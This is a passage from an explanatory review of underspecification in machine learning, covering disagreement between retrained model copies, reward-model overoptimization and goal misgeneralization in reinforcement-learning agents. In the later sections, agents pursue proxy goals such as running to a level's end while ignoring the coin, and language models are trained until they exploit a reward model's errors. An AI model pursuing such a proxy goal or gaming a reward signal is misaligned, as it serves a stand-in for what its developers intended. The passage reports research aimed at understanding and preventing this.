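ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16 percent of ImageNet pictures and 51 percent of ObjectNet pictures. Part of the gap comes from the choice of categories, since the copies disagreed on 24.5 percent of pictures from the 113 ImageNet categories that ObjectNet also covers.

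Disagreement can also rise just because errors do, since two copies must agree when both are right but can choose different labels when both are wrong. The copies were wrong on 24 percent of ImageNet pictures and 74 percent of ObjectNet pictures, and in each case the disagreement rate was about two-thirds of the error rate. D'Amour and colleagues provided better evidence by shuffling the errors among the copies. The real spread of ObjectNet scores was wider than nearly all the shuffled ones (p = 0.002). On ordinary ImageNet the spread was not unusual (p = 0.2), which fits Jordan's finding.

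Even on familiar pictures, copies with almost the same score disagree about many individual cases. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Some call the set of models with low error, which is much the same as the near-optimal set, a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that predictive multiplicity usually refers to conflicts on familiar data, whereas work on underspecification studies differences that appear on unfamiliar data.

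If 35 percent of retrained copies label a certain group of blurry photographs "cat", about 35 percent of those photographs usually do show cats, according to Jordan's analysis. This disagreement reflects uncertainty in the pictures. Disagreement about a cow on a beach can have a different cause, since a person would be certain the picture shows a cow.

### Medical models

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set, and a test that allowed for the new camera's smaller number of photographs (287 against 3,712) gave p = 0.007. The relation between predicted and actual risk also differed clearly between two of the copies on the new camera, though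 it was almost the same for both on the four familiar cameras.

The evidence was weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Ten copies seemed to vary more on some skin types than on the test set as a whole, but when D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels, the copies often varied as much on random groups of the same size.

| Skin type | Pictures | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
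| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out. If the four tests were independent and only chance were at work, at least one would give a p-value of 0.03 or less about 11 percent of the time. D'Amour and colleagues describe the result as exploratory.

Another network used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Hospitals order blood tests in patterns that depend on staffing and ward routines as well as on illness, so a network could learn the routines of the hospitals in its data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three kinds of network unit. When they shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seeds changed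 many of their decisions, mostly different ones. A version trained without the time of day had an equal held-out score, so the data did not force the network to use that cue.

In their genetic example, they varied the input features instead of the seed. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. Many variants nearly always occur together, so researchers group them and use one variant to represent each group. Which variant they choose hardly matters for prediction in the original population, but it can matter in other populations if the chosen variant doesn't affect the trait itself and only tends to occur with one that does.

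D'Amour and colleagues used data from British participants in a large health study to build 1,000 scores with different representatives. The scores predicted about equally well for other British participants, but their accuracy varied far more among non-British participants. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A standard method of choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice in the British group and no better in the other. These models are simple sums, so the problem can occur without the complexity of neural networks.

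### Word order and stereotypes

Language allows a clearer test, because researchers can write sentences for which a shortcut and the intended rule give opposite answers. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small final layer.

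The copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary examples, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of them on average. McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the copies would infer "the clerk thanked the judge" from sentences such as "the judge thanked the clerk". The inference is wrong, but a model that checks only whether the same words appear in both sentences would accept it. On these subject–object swaps, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would give about 50 percent. A copy that scored zero gave the answer predicted by the word-overlap shortcut every time.

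The stress test had six main categories, and results were reasonably consistent in five of them. In three of the six, the shortcuts under test give the right answer, so high scores there are weak evidence of which rule a copy learned. Scores varied mainly on sentences with the same words in a different arrangement, where they ranged from 5 to 55 percent, so even the best copies were unreliable.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up result on the same 100 copies, in which those that used sentence structure and those that relied on word overlap lay in separate valleys of the loss surface. This suggests that fine-tuning reached different solutions rather than slightly different points around the same one.

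McCoy and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from general text. They pretrained five copies of a larger BERT and fine-tuned each 20 times. Both stages affected which shortcuts the fine-tuned models used.

One of their tasks was to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. To look for gender stereotypes, they calculated, for each occupation,

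similarity("a woman is walking", "a nurse is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a nurse is walking"),

with other occupations in place of "nurse". They compared the results with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 between copies, although all the copies did the main task about equally well. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

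Copies that scored higher on the main tasks did not clearly rely more on stereotypes, so good performance didn't require relying on them heavily. But even the lowest correlations were well above zero, which suggests that something the copies shared, such as their training text, pushed them the same way. Tests of bias can also be unreliable, and van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, suspect that this explains much of the variation between seeds on several bias benchmarks. Random errors are unlikely to explain all of the variation that D'Amour and colleagues found, because the largest pattern of disagreement among their 20 fine-tunings of one BERT model was associated with occupations dominated by one sex.

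### Reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. A common version assigns each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y) and sets

probability that people prefer y₂ to y₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]).

A reward model's predicted preferences depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of these predictions, so the data don't determine the constant. This ambiguity is harmless, but it makes raw scores hard to compare. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models with the same training gave quite different rewards to the same answers. Some of that difference may come only from the arbitrary constant.

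In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) added a small penalty that fixes the constant. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters (weights), and fine-tuned each network five times for each of three tasks. For a given size and task, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

They then used the reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a language model. In both summarization and helpful dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time, at every size. This disagreement alone might be harmless, since several answers could be equally good, but reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen answers much lower than the model that chose them did.

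Some overrating is inevitable when a reward model picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, because its scores are imperfect and picking the highest favours answers it overrates. But reward models from the same pretraining run also scored the chosen answers higher than reward models from other runs did, which selection alone doesn't explain. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that models with the same pretraining share errors. The gap in scores did not disappear in the larger models.

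Training a language model to produce answers that one reward model scored highly increased the disagreement among the reward models. Using a reward model in this way creates unfamiliar inputs for it, because the training shifts the language model towards answers unlike those that people had compared. The more freely the language model could move away from its original behaviour, the less the reward models agreed about how to rank its answers.

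Combining five reward models reduced the problem but did not remove it, because all five shared some errors. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. Anyone who took agreement among the reward models as a sign that they had learned what people want would have missed these errors.

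Later work found similar variation in reward models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that a reward model's overall benchmark score varied by about 0.011 across five seeds, while its score on a part that tests subtle differences in preference varied by 0.072. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) changed the base model instead of the seed. Reward models built on Llama leaned towards words about agency, and those built on Gemma leaned towards words about communion, or connection with others. More preference data reduced the difference, but a large gap remained between two models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. This shows that even a large set of human preferences can leave part of the result dependent on the base model. It doesn't show that one complete training procedure is underspecified, because Llama and Gemma come from different companies and learned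 from different text.

### Whether larger models vary less

Copies of larger language models do become more alike in some ways. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained five copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured how much the copies' next-word probabilities differed. Early in training, the copies grew less alike even as each got better at prediction. The larger ones then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Agreement stayed poor on rare words, which have few examples in the training data.

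Van der Wal and colleagues released most of those models. They found that benchmark scores were largely stable across ten copies at each size, apart from two unusual runs at the largest size. Agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Copies seem to agree more about grammar. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), three copies mostly agreed about which of two sentences was grammatical and tended to disagree most on the constructions they handled worst.

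Scale can also change how many copies learn a skill at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that on some tasks the copies fall into two groups, one that succeeds and one that fails. The share that succeeds rises with model size, as *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports. Variation between copies could therefore grow before it shrinks as models pass the size at which a skill first appears.

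Results on unfamiliar inputs are mixed. In the table of ImageNet results, BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated pictures but more on pictures with altered contrast. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared speech-recognition models. Across six seeds, the word error rate differed by at most 0.04 points on familiar recordings but by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. With a decoder four times as large, the figures were 0.06 and 2.66 points. The runs with the larger decoder used only three seeds, and three runs usually span a narrower range than six, but this probably does not explain the whole reduction from 8.57 to 2.66 points.

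In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation between seeds on a coding benchmark was 0.7 to 1.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 0.5 or less for one with 32 billion. These are rough estimates, based on three seeds at each size. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between seeds was about twice as large as the uncertainty from testing a model on only 1,000 questions. Some differences between methods that the researchers had earlier reported were too small to distinguish from this variation.

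Pretraining a large model many times is very expensive, and both studies varied only the later stages of training, which may hide much of the variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied models with at most 1 billion parameters. They found that patterns of refusal to harmful requests correlated at 0.98 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.81 between runs that differed only in seed, and 0.78 between runs on different data. Scale has made retrained copies of a model more alike on average, but there is no good evidence that scale has removed their differences on unfamiliar inputs, and the full experiment, which would repeat pretraining, is missing for the largest models.

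### What a handful of copies can miss

Agreement between retrained copies of a model doesn't show that the data determined the answer, because the copies also share an inductive bias. For example, the plain network that sorted stars and moons by position would probably do so again if retrained with another random seed.

Training may also only occasionally find the rule that people intended. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models on strings of facts about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the stress test mixed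 the two groups.

The models' final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another, and after fine-tuning their median accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind was 89 percent. But their accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7 to 50 percent, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30 percent. Someone who trained five copies would have had about a three in four chance of getting none that reached 30 percent, and might have concluded that training on this data could not produce a better model.

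The task was possible for such a network, despite the failures. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates inside the network during training, and accuracy on mixed groups rose from 17 to 90 percent. They also trained two poor models to imitate the internal representations of a good one, which raised their accuracy to about 28 percent. Training them to imitate its next-word predictions brought no such improvement. Models with similar outputs on familiar text can therefore differ internally in ways that affect what they learn next.

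Changing the seed explores only a small part of the near-optimal set. D'Amour and colleagues note that developers also choose the batch size, the learning rate and how the weights are initialized, among other things, and that varying these together would probably reveal far more predictors with equal held-out scores. In their epidemic example, changing the starting value of a single parameter was enough to change the forecast.

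Teney and colleagues searched for such predictors directly. They trained several models at once and penalized any two that responded to the same small changes in an input, because different initial weights do not always produce substantially different models. The penalty led the models to use predictive features that ordinary training had ignored. In one case, three models that answered questions about photographs gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the picture.

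## Training sets built so that two rules fit

To tell whether retrained copies of a model agree because of the data or because of a shared inductive bias, researchers can build a training set in which two cues each predict the answer perfectly, so a rule based on either cue fits every example. They then test the trained model on cases where the cues point to different answers and count how often it follows each one. Since the training data favors neither cue, a consistent preference must come from the inductive bias.

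The stars and moons experiment was a small example of this kind, with shape and position as the competing cues. Researchers can interpret such an experiment only if they know that the model can learn each rule when only that rule fits the training data, because a model that cannot detect one cue can only learn the other. The test cases also have to separate the two cues without changing anything else. This has been difficult even with pictures of cats.

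### Texture and shape

A photograph of an elephant shows both its outline and its wrinkled skin, and a classifier could learn to recognize elephants by either. Small patches of a photograph carry a lot of information. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The right label was among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 93 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

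To find out which cue ordinary training favours, they made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The table leaves out the many answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

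| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The networks could have learned to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the outlines but made the texture useless as a cue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81 percent of the time.

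That network had the right label among its top five guesses for 83 percent of ordinary photographs, ten percentage points less than the network trained normally. Some of the gap probably arose because it had never seen an ordinary photograph in training. But texture may also carry information that shape lacks. In that case, a rule based on shape would not fit ImageNet as well as one based on texture, and the preference for texture would reflect the data as well as the inductive bias.

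Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional networks). They point out that the borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that they filled the background as well as the object, which gave the texture category a larger share of the picture. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

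Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary pictures, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges. Twenty people did the same task, choosing their answers from an alphabetical list of names. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

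| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. A network that used only texture should have stayed accurate when pieces of the image were shuffled, because each piece keeps its texture, but the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy on the finer grid.

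The comparison is uneven, though. By the paper's measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Networks may have relied on the remaining texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the loss of shape.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, and Burgert and colleagues count the parts of an object as local shape. The two tests also measure different things, since the cue a network follows when cues conflict need not be the one whose removal most reduces its performance. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies more than people do on small-scale detail.

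They also agree that the architecture does not fix the preference. Training on repainted pictures changed which cue a ResNet-50 followed, and a modern training recipe more than doubled its accuracy on finely shuffled pictures. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical and satellite images, the medical classifiers depended more on colour and the satellite classifiers more on texture.

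### Predictive cues and available ones

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple rules rather than complex ones that fit as well or better. Researchers have measured it by training networks on data in which more than one cue predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which networks preferred a cue with a linear relation to the label over one that required a nonlinear calculation, in some cases even when the linear cue predicted the label less well. When two cues in an image were equally predictive, networks mostly learned to represent the one that a linear model could more easily decode from the untrained network.

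Hermann and colleagues separate two properties of a cue. Its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial data in which they could vary each property independently. The label y is −1 or +1. There are two cues, a shortcut z_s and a core cue z_c, and each has a bell-shaped distribution with mean yμ and variance 1. The sign of a cue then matches the label with probability

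ρ = Φ(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger μ makes a cue more predictive. The network does not receive the cues directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions and the α's set the size of each cue in the input. Multiplying a cue by 10 adds no information, and an ideal classifier would compensate by giving it a tenth of the weight.

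The core cue was right 90 percent of the time in every experiment, and the shortcut was right at most that often. To measure how much a classifier relied on the shortcut, Hermann and colleagues compared its decisions with those of two simple rules, one for each cue. They then subtracted the reliance of the statistically best classifier, because some use of the shortcut was justified:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the best classifier.

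When the cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was large enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core cue and right 85 percent of the time, deeper networks were more biased toward it. Passing the core cue through random nonlinear layers first, which made it harder to recover, also increased the bias.

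Linear models showed little bias on this data, which had no noise features. The linear model of Puli and colleagues favoured a large feature, but it could also use 298 noise features to fit the exceptions.

A mathematical analysis agrees with the experiments. For a very wide network with one hidden layer that sets negative numbers to zero, and under several approximations, Hermann and colleagues found that the network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

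α₁μ₁ > α₂μ₂.

Size and predictivity therefore trade off. A cue that is right 90 percent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85 percent of the time has μ = 1.04. By this formula, the weaker cue has more influence once it is about 24 percent larger. For a linear network, the difference in sensitivity is zero whatever the sizes. The result gives the direction of the preference, but the experiments are better evidence of its strength.

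In pictures, the size of a cue can be the area it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger object, even when its colour predicted the label less well. This could help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

The researchers tested this idea on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99 percent of the time. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell far more than it would for an ideal classifier. Predictivity alone could not explain this drop, so the researchers inferred that the background was more available than the bird. Accuracy on those pictures improved when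 they made the birds larger, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour, which is direct evidence that availability matters.

A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the true label may be hard to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rose with that correlation. When there are several shortcuts, the measure can also miss those that the network learns later.

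### When language models come to prefer grammar

Networks can start a task with different inductive biases. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether pretraining on text makes a language model prefer grammatical rules to superficial ones. They made 20 ambiguous tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features.

In one task, the model had to sort sentences into two classes. The grammatical rule was that the main verb ends in "-ing". "Cats who eat mice are purring" meets it, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not, because its main verb is "purr", not "eating". The surface rule was that the sentence contains the word "the". In the ambiguous training set, every sentence in the first class met both conditions and every sentence in the other class met neither. Each test sentence met exactly one condition.

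Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on datasets of 1 million to 1 billion words. They also used the public version, which they estimated had been trained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned each model on the tasks, for a total of 3,471 runs. The score was the correlation between a model's answers and the grammatical rule on the test sentences. A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the surface cue.

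They also fine-tuned every model on each feature alone, and excluded results from models that could not learn the feature reliably. Most models could, including many with little pretraining, so when a model preferred the surface rule, it was usually still able to detect the grammatical feature.

When every training sentence fit both rules, only the public model showed a consistent preference for the grammatical rule, and even it often followed the surface cue. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. The table shows roughly how many of these sentences the models needed before they began to favor the grammatical rule over the surface cue across the tasks.

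| Words of pretraining | Revealing sentences needed, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | often none |

These averages combine tasks with very different results. Most models followed grammar without any revealing sentences when the surface cue was sentence length, but had a strong bias toward the cue when it was capitalization. In a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalized titles, the public model needed 10 revealing sentences, while models with 100 million or 1 billion words of pretraining needed 100.

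The public model's text also came from a wider range of sources, so comparing 1 billion words with 30 billion does not isolate the effect of quantity. But the trend appears even among the models that Warstadt and colleagues themselves trained on similar text. In these experiments, models could detect grammatical features long before they tended to rely on them, and the extra pretraining mostly changed which features they used.

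This matters for human concepts because a language model starts fine-tuning with biases learned from human text. If that text made the intended distinction prominent, a few ambiguous examples may be enough to teach it. But pretraining could also favour an unintended distinction that is common in text, and the experiment tested only distinctions that linguists had chosen in advance.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

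In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward for some of their results. Training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward. The reward can fit several goals, just as a set of labels can fit several rules.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only if it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right end" led to the same reward. The training set had 100,000 different levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a route.

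When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Its skill carried over to the new levels, but it used it to reach the wrong place.

The agent still collects many coins, because they often lie in its path. A later paper on the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The standard agent did not turn aside to collect coins, and its small advantage could have come from avoiding lava and monsters better.

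Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and reached the same conclusion. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

A little variety in where the coin appeared during training greatly changed the agents' behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels (about 2,000), the agent became much more likely to go to it, and a larger share increased the effect. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every level, but only within the last fifth of the level. Their agent then found coins anywhere in a level, although most of those positions were new to it.

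"Go to the end" is only one description of what the agent learned. It might have learned to go to the wall, or to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

The agent also had a critic, a separate component that estimated future reward and guided the training of the agent's actions. Its estimates were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. So under the same training, the critic learned to assign high value to the wall and the action-choosing part learned to move right, but neither learned to value the coin.

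Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test to distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence. They compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One explanation is that the path serves some reward function R, and the other is that it follows a fixed table of responses d. Averaging over the possibilities gives

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the prior weight on each possibility. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. They checked the test on paths that they generated in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong place were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random when the starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in the video games they judged the agents' goals from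 behaviour.

Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that also applies outside reinforcement learning. A model's goal has misgeneralized if the model could easily learn to do the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. This definition does not require the model to contain an explicit goal or to want anything.

Shah and colleagues took one of their examples from an existing agent that had not been built to show the effect. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it did not know in advance. During training, another program sometimes accompanied it and visited the spheres in the correct order, so following this partner was a good strategy. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that went in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it received a penalty for each mistake and its input included its past rewards.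 It scored much worse than an agent that moved at random.

Simply failing would have done less harm. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it only got stuck. Training had also required the agent to predict the partner's position, which may have made the partner an especially easy cue to use.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in each dialogue asked for their values before answering. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. The ten samples fit both "ask for any missing values" and "ask at least one question". However, the prompt also included written instructions to give the answer once all the values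 were known, so the prompt as a whole favoured the intended rule.

### How many revealing cases are enough

A rare exception in the training data reveals the difference between two goals, but an agent that ignores it loses very little reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this using the intended goal, called the true goal, and its rival, called the proxy goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still earn over C less than the maximum reward under the true goal. In the remaining levels, pursuing the proxy goal perfectly also earns the most true reward.

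Suppose that total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the distinguishing levels make up a share α of those in training and a share β of those the agent meets in use. If training stops at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, then one acceptable agent pursues the proxy goal perfectly and, in use, falls more than βC short of the best average reward.

The proof uses an agent that always pursues the proxy goal. This agent loses nothing in the ordinary training levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if α is 1 percent, C is 0.5, and every level in use is distinguishing, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.5 in use. This extends the earlier arithmetic about rare beach photographs from labels to goals. The theorem shows only that such an agent exists, and whether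 training finds it depends on the inductive bias.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also analyse minimax training. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, whereas minimax training minimizes an agent's worst regret over all distributions of levels. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it gets. They assume that the agent observes the whole level, so some agent has zero regret in every level. Any agent within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on every distribution of the available levels, including the one it will meet in use.

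This guarantee requires more than the original training data. The training program must be able to produce levels that distinguish the goals, and the reward in those levels must be correct. In effect, an adversary searches for cases that would expose the wrong goal and adds them to the training.

They tested both approaches in three small maze games. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, which follows an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent collected keys to open chests. Only chests earned a reward, and chests outnumbered keys in most training levels. An agent that learned to seek keys would keep collecting them in levels where it already had enough.

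With ordinary training, agents pursued the dish unless about 1 percent of training levels distinguished the two rules. For the corner and the keys, the share had to reach about 10 percent. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 percent, the smallest nonzero share they tried, was very effective in CoinRun. Warstadt and colleagues needed between 0.1 and 1 percent to change the behaviour of most of their language models. The share needed depends on the pair of rules and on what the learner has learned before.

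Minimax methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method could modify levels and had access to the best possible reward in each one. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

Real training programs would usually have to estimate the best possible reward. In the game with keys and chests, the method that modified levels did worse than ordinary training when it relied on such estimates. High rewards were rare in the distinguishing levels, so the program underestimated the best possible reward there and failed to identify those levels as having high regret.

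### Colour, shape and the order of training

Langosco and colleagues also compared colour and shape as cues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent followed colour rather than shape, going to the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

A larger study found the opposite tendency. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects in mazes, using three colours and four shapes. An agent that had learned to find a red cross might have learned to look for red things, for crosses, or for any object at all. On average, shape affected the agents' later choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. The two results suggest that the outcome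 depends on the particular colours, shapes and network, and that it would be too general to say networks prefer either shape or colour.

Brown and Young also studied agents that learned one goal after another. They trained 12 agents on a single object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes that were new to it.

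The training did not require the agents to choose consistently between two objects. To test whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. They calculated the probability that the agent would choose one object over another from the difference between the two scores, using the same formula that reward models use for answers. This describes each agent with 24 scores instead of a separate preference for each of the 276 pairs. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, so the agents had fairly orderly preferences in situations that their training had left open.

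Those preferences reflected the agents' whole training history. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature's influence, and the agents learned much less about the new feature.

The order in which an agent learns its goals can affect what it later pursues. Suppose one agent learns to find a red cross and then a red diamond, while another learns the same goals in reverse. In the second stage, the first agent can already reach the reward by following red, so it has little reason to learn about diamonds. The second agent likewise has little reason to learn about crosses. Brown and Young found that reversing the order could significantly change the final preferences when the goals shared a feature. Knowing which goals the agents had trained on, without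 knowing the order, would therefore not be enough to predict what they would pursue.

Brown and Young represented an agent's goals with a few numbers and simulated how each stage of training would change them. Their model predicted the agents' choices well, including after types of training that they had not used to fit it. Underspecified data can therefore still lead to predictable behaviour when researchers know the inductive bias and the training history. However, the agents were small networks in mazes of 8 by 8 squares, and they went through at most two stages of training.

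### How often real data contain such ties

Few real datasets have two cues that occur together in every example. A large collection of photographs, for instance, will probably include a few cows on beaches. Since ten sentences in 10,000 could change which rule a language model followed, an experiment that removes every exception may exaggerate how often models would follow the wrong rule in practice.

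Including exceptions in the training set does not always teach agents the intended rule, though. In the corner game, agents still pursued the corner when it was the wrong goal in several percent of the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around the corner of a maze, the agents also kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

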